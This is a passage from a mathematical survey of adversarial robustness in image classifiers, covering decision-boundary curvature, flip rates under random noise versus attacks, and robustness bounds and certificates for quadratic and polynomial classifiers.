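The VGG-19 result also helps explain the 4% excess in the subspace experiment. If a steady bend away from the image caused all of it, the boundary's radius of curvature would be about 1,250Δ. In 150,528 dimensions, random noise could then never flip 1.5% of the labels, because that requires a radius of curvature of at least 64,000Δ. But noise did flip 1.5% of the labels in the noise experiment, at close to the predicted noise radius. The excess therefore probably comes mostly from the attack or from bends that do not continue far along the boundary.

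Image compression offers a practical test. Rounding colour values to a few levels adds roughly uniform noise, so the theory predicts how many levels an image needs to keep its label. If an attacker could change an image's label by moving every value by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 255, the formula of Franceschi and colleagues predicts that eight levels (3 bits) are enough to keep it, even though rounding to eight levels changes values by up to about 16. The prediction was a good approximation on 8,000 ImageNet photographs, and most kept their label at about 3 bits despite visible damage.

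Another experiment added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs, with the same total variance for each photograph. At q = 15%, the theory predicts a noise radius between ½√d · Δ and 2√d · Δ, wherever the white pixels are. The measured radius was roughly in this range for most photographs, but it could exceed the upper limit in those with many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the boundary's direction is not random relative to this noise. If the background has little effect on the network's output, noise placed there has to be much stronger to flip the label.

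### Accurate, stable under noise and easy to attack

The square-root law explains how a classifier can resist noise at one input and still be easy to attack there. Sutton and colleagues built a model in which this happens at almost every input of an accurate classifier. Two classes each occupy a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, with centres 2ε apart, so the balls overlap heavily when ε is small. The classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. In high dimension, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so most points of each class lie about ε from the boundary.

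For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, with points uniform in each ball, the theorems of Sutton and colleagues guarantee that:

- the classifier mislabels at most one point in ten million;
- an attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but about one point in ten million;
- random noise of length up to 1, ten times the typical boundary distance, causes errors at most 2.1% of the time.

A direct calculation for the last case gives an error rate of about 0.004%, so the third bound is about 500 times too high. This is mainly because the proof allows the data point and the noise to point in the same direction, with a combined length of up to 2. In high dimensions they are almost perpendicular, and their combined length is close to 1.4.

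In this model, the plane is the most accurate classifier available without more knowledge of the two distributions, and an attacker can follow the gradient along the shortest route to it. The weakness therefore does not come from overfitting or from an oddly shaped boundary.

The difference between noise and attacks disappears when Sutton and colleagues replace the balls with two half-balls whose flat faces touch. Typical points are then about 1/√d from the boundary, and random noise of length r moves them towards or away from it by about r/√d. Both distances shrink at the same rate as d grows, so the flip rate does not vanish. For noise of length 1, it tends to 25%, while the published lower bound gives about 12.5%. Sampling can therefore detect a nearby boundary, provided its distance is no larger than about r/√d.

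They also allow the boundary to be an uneven surface with slopes of at most L relative to a plane. Such a surface can come closer to x by as much as Lr over a sideways distance r. Their bound therefore decreases exponentially with dimension only while the noise is shorter than about 1/L times the distance to the boundary. For slopes of up to 0.1, this guarantees resistance to noise up to about ten times that distance, however large d is. The guarantee is weaker because the surface may have corners and bend repeatedly.

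### What the CIFAR-10 rates imply

The CIFAR-10 experiment of Sutton and colleagues also tests the flat formula. In the median pair of classes, their attack succeeded on 91.88% of the correctly classified training images and 89.96% of the test images. Random noise of twice the attack's length caused errors on 0.02% of these training images and 0.17% of the test images. At five times the length, both shares were still below 3%. An image counts if even one of 2,000 draws causes an error, so a share of 0.17% could correspond to an average flip rate of less than one in a million.

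The flat formula predicts even fewer errors. If the attack had found the exact boundary distance and the boundaries were flat, noise ten times as long as that distance would have a flip rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. With 2,000 draws per image, about three images in 100,000 would show at least one flip, but 40.57% of test images did.

The attack could account for this if it overestimates the distance to the boundary. It computes one gradient and tries 256 step lengths in that direction, so it misses shorter routes in other directions. If the boundaries are flat, matching the measured shares would require the attack to overestimate the distance by a factor of at least 1.6 on about 40% of the images, 3.3 on about 2.6% and 8 on about 0.2%, which is plausible for such a simple attack. Boundaries that bend around the images would have the same effect, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the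 two explanations.

Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, depart from the formula in the other direction. With d = 784 and a flat boundary, noise ten times as long as the attack should flip the label at least 0.25% of the time, so at least 99% of the images should show a flip in 2,000 draws. Only 57.43% of the test images did. If the attack overestimates the distance to the boundary, the discrepancy is even larger, because the formula predicts more flips at a smaller distance. The boundaries therefore cannot be flat at this scale for many of the images. One possible cause is that such strong noise pushes every image towards the same one of the two labels, so images that already have this label would rarely flip.

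### Measured curvature

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature directly instead of inferring it from slices. They compared two ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Both networks used smooth activations in place of ReLU so that the curvature is well defined. For each of 50 test images, they used attacks to find up to ten boundary points and calculated the curvature in every direction at each point.

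At every boundary point, the boundary bent around the image in some directions and away from it in others. For the ordinary network, the average curvature tended to be negative near the images (negative curvature means that the boundary bends away). The adversarially trained network had flatter boundaries. In both networks, the curvature was much smaller in random subspaces than in subspaces built from attack directions, and the two networks also differed less in the random subspaces. The effect of random noise depends mostly on the boundary's shape in random directions, so these measurements help explain why the flat formula works as well as it does for noise.

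Other results from the same study show where the formula fails. If a boundary is flat, a perturbation perpendicular to the shortest one runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Even with nine competing labels and nine flat boundaries, an attacker could find at most nine mutually perpendicular directions that change the label. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for each of 100 images and stopped the search there. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the first direction reached the ordinary network's boundary within a distance of about 0.1 for half of the images, and the tenth reached it within 0.25 for about 89%.

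This could make the flat formula underestimate the flip rate. At the formula's 1% noise radius of 23.8Δ, random noise has a component of about 3Δ within any fixed 50-dimensional subspace. If most directions in the attack subspace reach the boundary within 3Δ, this noise might flip the label far more often than 1% of the time. But the noise also moves the image in more than 3,000 other directions, and the boundary may recede as it does. Paiton and colleagues did not measure flip rates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

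### When sampling ranks classifiers as an attack does

In "Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" (2019), Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and Cubuk compared networks' error rates in Gaussian noise with the distances to the nearest errors that attacks found. If the boundary is flat and noise with standard deviation σ per colour value causes errors at rate q, the nearest error is at distance z_q · σ. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.1 and q = 1%, this distance is 0.23, while the noise has a length of about 39. If a network's boundary is roughly flat, occasional errors in visible noise should therefore mean that it also has errors very close to the clean image.

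For flat boundaries, sampling and attacks rank two classifiers for images of the same size in the same order, because the noise radius at a given input is the boundary distance times a factor that depends only on d and q. Moderate curvature doesn't change the ranking if the distances differ a lot. In the comparison by Paiton and colleagues, the median boundary distance was about 0.1 for the ordinary network and about 0.8 for the adversarially trained one. If the ordinary network's boundary curved away from the input with a radius of 2,000Δ and the adversarially trained network's boundary were flat, its noise radius would be between 6 and 7 times the ordinary network's, instead of 8 times.

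A more strongly curved boundary could reverse the ranking. At a boundary distance of 0.1, if the boundary curves away from the image with a constant radius of about 110, the flip rate stays below 1% at every noise length. The ordinary network would then look more robust to noise than the adversarially trained one, even though an attacker needs a perturbation only an eighth as large to fool it.

The choice of radius also matters. At noise length 1, the flat formula gives a flip rate of about 10⁻⁸ for a network with a boundary distance of 0.1 and a far smaller rate for one with a distance of 0.8. A million draws would almost certainly show no flips for either network, so the two would appear equally robust. The tester can avoid this problem by increasing the noise for each network until flips are common enough to count, then comparing the radii.

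Averaging flip rates over images can reverse the robustness ranking of two classifiers even when all boundaries are flat. Suppose classifier A has a boundary distance of 1 at 99% of its images and 0.01 at the remaining 1%, while classifier B has a distance of 0.5 at every image. For d = 3,072 and noise of length 10, the average flip rate is about 0.48% for A and 0.28% for B, so B looks more robust. But an attacker limited to perturbations of length 0.6 succeeds on 1% of A's images and on all of B's. The average flip rate depends heavily on a few very fragile images, whereas the attacker's success rate counts every image within reach equally. Reporting the distribution of noise radii across images would show this difference.

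Training for one kind of robustness, random or adversarial, does not necessarily improve the other. Sutton and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise of length up to about 32. This did not significantly reduce the share of images vulnerable to adversarial attack, and it lowered accuracy considerably. PRBench (2025) scores training methods on both kinds of robustness, so its users don't have to assume that improving one improves the other.

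## Bounds for polynomial classifiers and how far they are from the truth

The comparisons above relied on attacks because nobody can compute the exact boundary distance of a large trained network. For a small polynomial classifier, however, short calculations give the boundary distance, the flip rate and the value of a theoretical bound, so we can calculate exactly how much slack each step of a proof introduces.

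### The limit for quadratic classifiers

The limit on robustness that Fawzi and colleagues prove for quadratic classifiers starts from a link between the score and the distance to the boundary. Let the sign of a single score f decide between two labels, and suppose that

Δ(x) ≤ τ · |f(x)|^γ

for every input in the region that contains the data, where τ is a positive constant and γ is above 0 and at most 1. Small scores then imply small distances. If the classifier is accurate, the average size of its score is close to a weighted difference between its average scores on the two classes. Lemma 4.1 combines these two facts:

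average Δ ≤ 4^(1−γ) · τ · (p₁m₁ − p₂m₂ + 2‖f‖R)^γ.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the positive and negative classes, m₁ and m₂ are the average scores on those classes, R is the error rate, and ‖f‖ is the largest absolute score in the region.

For a linear classifier, γ is 1 and the link between score and distance is an equality. Lemma 6.1 shows that γ is 1/2 for a quadratic classifier with score f(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix. A step of length √(f(x)/ν) in the right direction along the eigenvector of A with the most negative eigenvalue, −ν, lowers a positive score f(x) to zero or below.

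Theorem 6.2 replaces the average scores with a property of the data:

average Δ ≤ 2√(K · ‖p₁C₁ − p₂C₂‖\* + 2KM²R).

The matrices C₁ and C₂ contain, for each class, the average product of every pair of pixels. The nuclear norm ‖·‖\* of a symmetric matrix is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. M is the largest length of an input, and K limits how far the most positive and most negative eigenvalues of A can differ in size. The published formula has M where the proof requires M², but the two are equal for images of length 1. If the two classes have similar average pixel products, no accurate quadratic classifier of this kind can have a large average distance to its boundary.

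### A quadratic classifier with known answers

The one-line images come in a four-pixel version, with a bright left or right column in one class and a bright top or bottom row in the other. Let x₁ and x₂ be the left column and x₃ and x₄ the right one, each from top to bottom. The classifier

f_quad(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

has a score of 1 for both vertical lines and −1 for both horizontal ones, whatever the value of the constant a that separates the classes in brightness. Each factor compares two diagonally opposite pixels, and the label changes when exactly one factor changes sign. For an image with a bright left column, both factors are 1. The shortest way to bring x₁ − x₄ down to 0 is to darken x₁ by ½ and brighten x₄ by ½, which is a perturbation of length 1/√2. The boundary distance is therefore 0.707, and by symmetry it is the same for all four images.

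For a = 0.05, the eigenvalues of A are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so K is 1. The nuclear norm is 1 + 4a = 1.2, and there are no errors. The theorem's limit is therefore 2√1.2 = 2.19, which is 3.1 times the true distance. Three steps of the proof contribute to that factor.

| After this step | Bound on the average Δ | Factor added |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.707 | |
| Lemma 6.1, distance from score | 1.000 | 1.41 |
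| Lemma 4.1, averaging | 2.000 | 2.00 |
| Theorem 6.2, pixel products | 2.191 | 1.10 |

The bound in Lemma 6.1 is too large by a factor of √2 because its perturbation moves along only one eigenvector. In terms of the eigenvectors, f_quad is the square of the contrast between the columns minus the square of the contrast between the rows. For the image above, these contrasts are 1 and 0. The lemma's perturbation keeps the first at 1 and raises the second to 1. The shortest perturbation lowers the first and raises the second by ½, so both become ½.

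The factor of 2 in Lemma 4.1 arises because the proof divides the data into four groups, by true class and predicted label, bounds each group separately and adds the bounds. The resulting constant counts all four groups, even though two are empty when the classifier makes no errors. Applying Jensen's inequality once to the whole data set gives the same lemma without the factor 4^(1−γ), which would halve every limit from Theorem 6.2. The remaining factor of √(1 + 4a) appears because the pixel products also reflect the difference in brightness between the classes, which f_quad does not use.

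A better classifier than f_quad could close almost none of the gap. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, the balls around them that extend to the decision boundary cannot overlap, so the two boundary distances add up to at most the distance between the inputs. Every vertical-line image is at distance √(2 + 16a²) = 1.428 from every horizontal-line image. Therefore, no error-free classifier of any kind can have an average boundary distance above 0.714, and f_quad's is within 1% of that.

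### The flip rate of the same classifier

The flip rate of f_quad also has an exact formula. The score depends only on the noise in two perpendicular directions, one for each factor. In four dimensions, uniform noise on a sphere of radius r, seen in those two directions alone, is uniform over a disc of radius r. The flip rate is the share of this disc on which exactly one factor has changed sign. Up to r = 1, this region consists of two separate segments cut off by straight lines at distance 0.707 from the centre, which gives

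p(x, r) = (2/π)(θ − sin θ cos θ), with cos θ = 0.707/r.

At r = 1 the flip rate is ½ − 1/π, or about 18%. It falls to 1% at r = 0.74, which is only 4% above the boundary distance. Sampling error would barely change this estimate, because the flip rate climbs from 0.5% to 2% between radii 0.73 and 0.76, and a line search with 500 draws per radius would nearly always end in that range. On this classifier, simply counting flips estimates the boundary distance far better than the theorem does.

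It also does better than a simple attack that follows the gradient of the score. At the image with the bright left column, this attack lowers both factors at the same rate. After a step of length t, the score is (1 − t)², which is never negative. The attack therefore reaches the boundary only at distance 1, where both factors are zero, and beyond that point the original label returns. Starting from a slightly perturbed image would break the symmetry.

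Sampling has this advantage only because the images are so small. If the same four pixels were part of a larger image whose other pixels were blank in both classes, the noise radius would grow like the square root of the number of pixels, as it does for linear classifiers. The boundary distance would stay at 0.707 and the theorem's limit at 2.19. The noise radius would pass 2.19 at 62 pixels and be about 7.7 for a 784-pixel image.

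### The quadratic limit on real images

Fawzi and colleagues evaluated the limit for their digit and photograph tasks with K = 1, the most favourable value. The limit is 1.4 for the digits, about seven times the distance of 0.19 that their attack found for the quadratic classifier. For the photographs, it is 0.87 without the error term and about 1.05 with it, given the classifier's training error of 4.2%. The attack distance for the photographs was 0.03.

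A much simpler bound is tighter than both figures. If a classifier makes no training errors, replacing a training image with the nearest one of the other class must change its label. Fawzi and colleagues report that the distance to that nearest image averages 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. The quadratic classifier has no training errors on the digits, so its average boundary distance there is at most 0.72. On the photographs, its 4.2% error rate makes the simple bound approximate, but the theorem's limit is still more than twice as large. Dropping the unnecessary factor of 2 from Lemma 4.1 would lower the theorem's limit for the digits to 0.70, barely below the simple bound.

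Fawzi and colleagues treat the gap between the limit and the photograph result as a sign that better training could make quadratic classifiers more robust. That may be true, but the limit is no evidence for it, because it is larger than the typical distance between the classes. They also argue that more flexible classifiers can be more robust, because the limit is larger for quadratic classifiers than for linear ones. The attack distances reported earlier fit this idea for the digits but not for the photographs, where the quadratic classifier did no better than the linear one.

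The square root in the theorem makes its bound weak whenever a classifier makes errors. For images of length 1, an error rate of 1% adds 2√0.02 = 0.28 to the bound, even if the two classes have identical pixel products. The bound would be weaker still for classifiers of higher degree. The score x₁³ is the cube of the distance to its boundary, so γ can be at most 1/3 for a family of cubic classifiers that includes it, and the error rate would then enter as a cube root. General results in algebraic geometry guarantee that suitable constants τ and γ exist, but Fawzi and colleagues derive explicit values only for linear and quadratic classifiers.

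### How many inputs lie near a polynomial boundary

Bounds on tubes extend to every degree, because they rely on counting intersections instead of estimating the score. Lotz (2012), in *On the Volume of Tubular Neighborhoods of Real Algebraic Varieties*, gives a complete proof with explicit constants. The main steps for the boundary of a polynomial classifier of degree D are:

1. The volume of a thin tube is about its full width, 2ε, times the surface area of the boundary. Curvature adds terms in higher powers of ε.
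2. By Crofton's formula, the surface area is proportional to the average number of times that a random straight line crosses the surface.
3. Along a straight line, the score is a polynomial of degree D in one variable, so it has at most D zeros and the line crosses the boundary at most D times.
4. Integrating this count over all lines that meet a given ball bounds the surface area inside the ball.

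The curvature terms need a similar count. Lotz cuts the surface with flat slices of two or more dimensions and counts the points where it faces a given direction. These points solve a system of polynomial equations, and Bézout's theorem limits the number of isolated solutions to the product of the equations' degrees.

The general tube theorem of Lezeau and Lotz covers polynomials as its simplest case. For a random point that is uniform in a ball of radius ρ, it gives

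P(within ε of the boundary) ≤ 2[(1 + (D + 1)ε/ρ)^d − (1 + ε/ρ)^d].

For thin tubes this is about 2dD · ε/ρ. The theorem requires a smooth boundary, meaning that the gradient of the score is nonzero everywhere on it. The boundary of f_quad consists of two planes that cross, which breaks this condition, but the bound still holds because adding a tiny constant to the score rounds off the crossing.

For a plane through the centre of the ball, the true probability in high dimension is about √(2d/π) · ε/ρ. The table compares the coefficients of ε/ρ.

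| Statement | Factor | For D = 1, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Lotz | 8dD | 24,576 |
| Lezeau and Lotz | 2dD | 6,144 |
| D crossings on every line, nothing else lost | dD | 3,072 |
| Exact, plane through the centre | √(2d/π) | 44 |

The newer theorem improves on the older one by a factor of 4. Lotz's older proof squares the polynomials to treat several equations at once, which doubles the degree. It also adds a separate tube around the rim where the ball cuts off the surface, which doubles the bound again. Lezeau and Lotz avoid both steps. A factor of 2 remains because their proof treats parts of the surface with positive and negative curvature separately, although curvature does not affect thin tubes.

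The largest loss, a factor of 69 in this example, comes from assuming that every line that meets the ball also crosses the boundary inside it. In high dimension, most such lines pass through the ball only near its surface, and 1.4% of them cross the central plane inside it. As a result, the full bound for a plane exceeds 100% when the true probability is about 0.45%.

This slack in the dimension occurs for planes but not for polynomials in general. Suppose the boundary is a sphere just inside the surface of the ball, which is the zero set of a quadratic polynomial. The ball's volume is concentrated near its surface, so a thin tube around this sphere has probability 2dε/ρ. The theorem's bound for D = 2 is 4dε/ρ, only twice as large. With D/2 such spheres nested closely together, the probability is dDε/ρ, so the bound is within a factor of 2 for every even degree. Any bound that depends only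 on the dimension and the degree must therefore grow in proportion to both.

The degree makes the bound looser when the boundary has fewer crossings than the degree allows. The cubic score x₁³ + x₁ has the same sign as x₁ everywhere, so its boundary is a single plane, but its thin-tube bound is three times as large as that of the linear score x₁. If the boundary consists of D different planes through the centre, the degree adds no looseness, and the bound is too large only by a factor of √(2πd), the same as for one plane.

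For f_quad and a ball of radius 1 around one of its images, the bound for ε = 0.01 is 17% and the true probability is about 1.2%. Part of this factor of 14 comes from the dimension. The rest comes from the bound allowing for a boundary anywhere in the ball, while the two planes are 0.707 from the centre.

### Gaussian inputs and noise sensitivity

The dependence on dimension disappears if the coordinates of a random input are independent standard normal variables. The Gaussian surface area of a classifier is the probability that such an input lies within ε of the boundary, divided by 2ε, in the limit of small ε. Kane (2018), in *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomials*, proves that this area is at most D/√(2π) for every polynomial classifier of degree D. For small ε, the probability that an input lies within ε of the boundary is therefore at most about 0.80Dε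 in any dimension.

A Gaussian input in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55. In a ball of that radius, the theorem of Lezeau and Lotz gives a bound of about 111Dε. Kane's bound does not have the factor of √(2πd) ≈ 139, and it is exact for a plane through the origin.

The nested spheres do not contradict this, because they depend on how points are distributed in a uniform ball. Half of the points in a ball of radius 55 lie within 0.013 of its surface, so one sphere can be close to many of them. But the lengths of Gaussian inputs vary by about 0.7 either way, so a thin tube around the sphere whose radius is their typical length has probability 1.13ε, which is below Kane's limit of 1.60ε for degree 2.

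Kane's proof also counts sign changes, but along circles instead of straight lines. Draw two independent Gaussian inputs X and Y and consider the circle of points cos φ · X + sin φ · Y. Each of these points is again a standard Gaussian input. On the circle, the score becomes a trigonometric polynomial with at most 2D zeros, so the label changes at most 2D times in a full turn. A step of angle θ, taken from a random place on the circle, therefore changes the label with probability of at most 2D · θ/2π, or

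P(label changes) ≤ Dθ/π.

This probability is the noise sensitivity of the classifier. The bound is exact for a plane through the origin. It is also sharp for small θ if the score is a product of D different linear functions that all vanish at the origin. The count along the circle covers only typical inputs, whereas much of a straight line through a ball lies where there are few inputs or none.

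Noise in a robustness test is usually added to the input, which makes the input slightly longer as well as turning it. For added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate, Kane bounds the average flip rate by

Dσ/π + (Dσ²/4) · √(d/π).

The second term allows for the extra length. For Gaussian inputs to f_quad and σ = 0.1, the bound is 6.9% and the exact average flip rate is 6.1%. The bound is thus 13% larger than the exact rate, a much smaller gap than in Theorem 6.2 for the same classifier.

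The two halves of Kane's result also give a population version of the square-root-of-dimension gap. For short perturbations, the share of inputs within distance r of the boundary is 2r times the surface area, and the average flip rate for noise of length r is 0.80r/√d times the surface area. An attacker can therefore flip √(2πd) times as many inputs as random noise of the same length. Both expressions are exact in the limit, so the gap does not come from loose bounds.

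### Polynomials with most inputs near the boundary

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, show that a polynomial classifier can have a constant share of its inputs very close to the boundary. Their example is the sign of the product x₁x₂⋯x_D. Its label changes when any one of the D factors changes sign, so the boundary distance is the smallest of the D absolute values. The probability that this is at most r is

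1 − (1 − P(|x₁| ≤ r))^D.

For D = 100 and r = 0.01, it is 55%. The inputs have a typical length of at least 10, so a perturbation of this size is tiny.

This is consistent with Kane's sharp bound on surface area, because the bound grows with the degree. For degree 100 it permits a surface area of about 40, which the product attains. Extrapolating from this area to r = 0.01 gives the tube around the boundary a probability of 80%, but the true probability is lower because the tubes around the 100 planes overlap. At any fixed degree, a small enough perturbation cannot move most inputs across the boundary, though a high enough degree can put most inputs within reach of a perturbation of fixed size.

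Many inputs can lie within a given distance of the decision boundary even when its surface area is small. If the only region with another label is a ball of radius δ, the points within r of it form a ball with (1 + r/δ)^d times its volume. A small ball therefore adds almost nothing to the surface area of the boundary, but much more to the volume of the tube around it at a larger radius.

High-degree polynomials arise naturally in learning theory. The standard algorithm for learning a linear classifier from noisy labels fits a polynomial of degree roughly 1/ε², where ε is the permitted excess error. For ε = 0.1, the degree is about 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Only 0.8% of Gaussian inputs would lie within 0.01 of the best linear classifier's boundary, but 55% could lie that close to the boundary of an equally accurate polynomial of that degree.

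In 3,072 dimensions, random noise of length 0.01 flips the label of the degree-100 product for only 0.57% of inputs on average. A test with one draw for each of 1,000 inputs would find about six flips, although an attacker could flip about 550 of the labels.

Lange and Vasilyan nevertheless use flip rates to repair such a classifier. They fit the polynomial under constraints on its noise sensitivity, then correct its labels one input at a time. The corrector samples noisy copies of an input and changes the input's label if too many of the copies get a different one. This procedure is close to randomized smoothing.

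The noise has to be much longer than the perturbations the classifier should resist. For example, if the noise has standard deviation 10r per coordinate, moving an input by r changes the probability of any event by at most 4 percentage points. Suppose that fewer than 10% of the noisy copies of x have a different label from x, and that the corrector acts when more than 80% disagree. If a point within r of x has a different label, at least 86% of its noisy copies have the label of x, so the corrector changes the point's label to match. After correction, the whole ball of radius r around x has one label.

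The drawback is a larger constant. For a linear classifier through the origin, the average flip rate at that noise level is at most 3.2r. At most 32r of the inputs can then have a flip rate of 10% or more, so the argument guarantees robustness for the rest. The exact share of inputs within r of the boundary is 0.80r. With these constants, the bound is therefore 40 times the exact share, a gap that the theorem's O(r) notation does not show.

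Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, explain why this method does not extend far beyond linear classifiers. If the region with one label is a thin band between two parallel planes, nearly all noisy copies of a point in the band fall outside it. The corrector would then give the band the label of its surroundings, even when the fraction of inputs in the band exceeds the permitted error.

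Their alternative is to control the range of the polynomial directly, that is, its largest and smallest value over a ball of radius r. Computing this range exactly is NP-hard in the worst case. They therefore fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a that stands for a radius, and require that

‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Q must increase at least as fast in a as in any direction of x. Moving x by up to r while lowering a from r to 0 can then never increase Q, so Q(x, r) is an upper bound on Q(·, 0) in the ball of radius r around x. Similarly, Q(x, −r) is a lower bound. The algorithm can enforce the condition only on average, so it also smooths the polynomial before using these bounds.

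The method covers every class of functions for which the share of Gaussian inputs within r of the boundary is at most a constant times r. Neither algorithm is practical for images, because both take at least roughly d^(1/ε²) steps, which is about 10²⁸⁹ for 784 pixels and ε = 0.1.

### Certificates for polynomial networks

A trained polynomial classifier needs a separate robustness certificate for each input. In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) developed what they describe as the first verification algorithm for polynomial networks. These networks have no activation functions. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by new weighted sums of the pixels, so a network with N layers computes a polynomial of degree N. The certificates apply to perturbations with a bounded change to each pixel, rather than a bounded Euclidean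 length.

To certify an input, the algorithm must show that the predicted label's score stays above every other score for all permitted changes. The simplest approach, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds for each value in the network, layer by layer. It is fast but treats the values as if they could vary independently.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues replace the score difference g with a convex function that is never larger. If pixel zᵢ can vary between lᵢ and uᵢ, they use

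g(z) + α · Σ(zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ).

Each product in the sum is zero or negative within the permitted range, so the new function is a lower bound on g. It is convex if α is at least half the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian of g (the matrix of its second derivatives) anywhere in the range. Gradient descent then finds the true minimum of the convex function, and a positive minimum certifies the input.

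If the minimum is not positive, the algorithm runs an attack. If the attack also fails, it splits the widest pixel range in half and repeats the procedure on both parts. With enough splitting, the lower bound and the attack's result converge to the exact minimum.

The four-pixel classifier f_quad shows how much the convex function can gain. A two-layer polynomial network with two hidden units can represent it as

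(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃ + 1) − (x₁ − x₄).

The most negative eigenvalue of its Hessian is −2, so α is 1. The table gives the largest change per pixel that each method certifies for the image with the bright left column and a = 0.05, without splitting and without limits on the pixel values.

| Method | Certified change per pixel | Share of the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds on the network | 0.134 | 27% |
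| Interval bounds on the four products | 0.212 | 42% |
| Convex lower bound | 0.354 | 71% |
| Exact | 0.500 | 100% |

Interval bounds are the loosest on the network form because x₁ − x₄ appears in it twice, and the method treats the two copies as independent. They would be exact on the factored form (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), where each pixel appears once, so their slack depends on how the network computes the polynomial as well as on the polynomial itself.

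Abad Rocamora and colleagues report much tighter lower bounds on trained polynomial networks than those from interval propagation or from DeepT-Fast, which tracks some of the relations between values. They tested networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and the larger photographs in STL-10.

The convex bound's advantage over interval bounds should be greatest for small perturbations. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the convex function is below the true score by at most αdε², where d is the number of pixels. The error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to ε, and for f_quad in network form it is 4ε. However, the convex bound's largest possible error grows with d, which is a weakness in high dimension. For degrees above 2, the Hessian also varies with the input, so the algorithm uses interval bounds to find a safe α, which brings back some of their looseness.

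Splitting can remove the remaining slack, but it may require a very large number of boxes. For f_quad and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the smallest possible score is 0.04, so the label cannot change. The convex lower bound is −0.14, which is too low to prove this, so the algorithm has to split. Halving the range of every pixel once gives 16 boxes for this four-pixel classifier and 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

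## Bounds that hold for every classifier in high dimension

The limits on robustness for linear and quadratic classifiers depend on the form of the score, but other limits hold for every classifier. These assume that the inputs are spread out over a high-dimensional space, so how useful they are for photographs depends on how photographs are distributed.

### Why a small error set is close to most inputs

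Suppose the inputs are uniform on a unit sphere in d dimensions, and a classifier mislabels 1% of them. By the isoperimetric inequality, among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a spherical cap has the least area within any given distance of it. The average distance from a random point to a cap covering 1% of the sphere is therefore an upper bound on the average distance to the errors, whether they form one patch or thousands of scattered ones.

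On an ordinary sphere (d = 3), a cap with 1% of the area extends only 11.5 degrees from its pole, so a point on the equator is 78.5 degrees from the cap. For d = 500, the cap extends 84 degrees, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near the equator. The average distance from a random point to the cap is then 0.104, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. For an error rate μ, the limit on the average distance is about z_μ/√d, where z_μ is z_q from the flat formula with q = μ (2.33 for 1%).

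Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. In high dimension, most points on the sphere lie close to any set that is not extremely small. For d = 500, at least 46% of the sphere is within 0.1 of any set that covers 1% of it, and at least 98% is within 0.2. Reducing the error rate raises the distance limit only slowly. To double the limit from 0.104, the error rate has to fall from 1% to less than two in a million.

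Counting errors on unperturbed inputs therefore gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, and the count does not have to be precise. For 10 errors in 1,000 inputs, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the error rate is 0.48% to 1.83%, but the distance limit only falls from 0.116 to 0.094 across that interval. If the decision boundary is the plane that cuts off the 1% cap, the flat formula gives a typical input a noise radius for q = 1% of roughly ten times its distance to the nearest error.

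### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task with this geometry. One class is uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred on the origin, with d = 500. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly by checking whether the length of the input is above a threshold such as 1.15.

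A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. An attack then followed the gradient of the loss, returning to the starting sphere after each step so that the true label never changed. From random points on the inner sphere, the attack reached an error at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

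Gilmer and colleagues put the network's error rate below 1 in 10 million. Twenty million draws produced no errors, which supports that figure with only 86% confidence. The 95% upper limit is 1.5 in 10 million.

This network's errors are closer to typical inputs than they have to be. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 28 in a million points of the inner sphere, so about 280 of 10 million random draws would have landed in it. The 95% upper limit on the inner sphere's error rate is 3 in 10 million, which would allow an average distance of at least 0.22.

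To test the limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. At several stages of training, they estimated each error rate from a million random points and each average distance to the nearest error from 100 attacks. The distances were always close to the theoretical optimum. A few were slightly above it, as one would expect if the attack sometimes misses the nearest error. They left the most accurate networks out of the comparison because a million random points contained no errors.

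Their proof sketch multiplies the distance to the cap by √2, which would raise the limit for a 1% error rate from 0.104 to 0.147. The factor appears to be a mistake, because near the equator a short step along the sphere towards the pole raises a point by almost the full length of the step. Their plotted curve omits the factor and matches the distances they measured to actual caps.

### How a network can be accurate with mostly wrong coefficients

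One of the three designs was a quadratic network, whose score in suitably rotated coordinates is

α₁x₁² + … + α_d·x_d² − 1.

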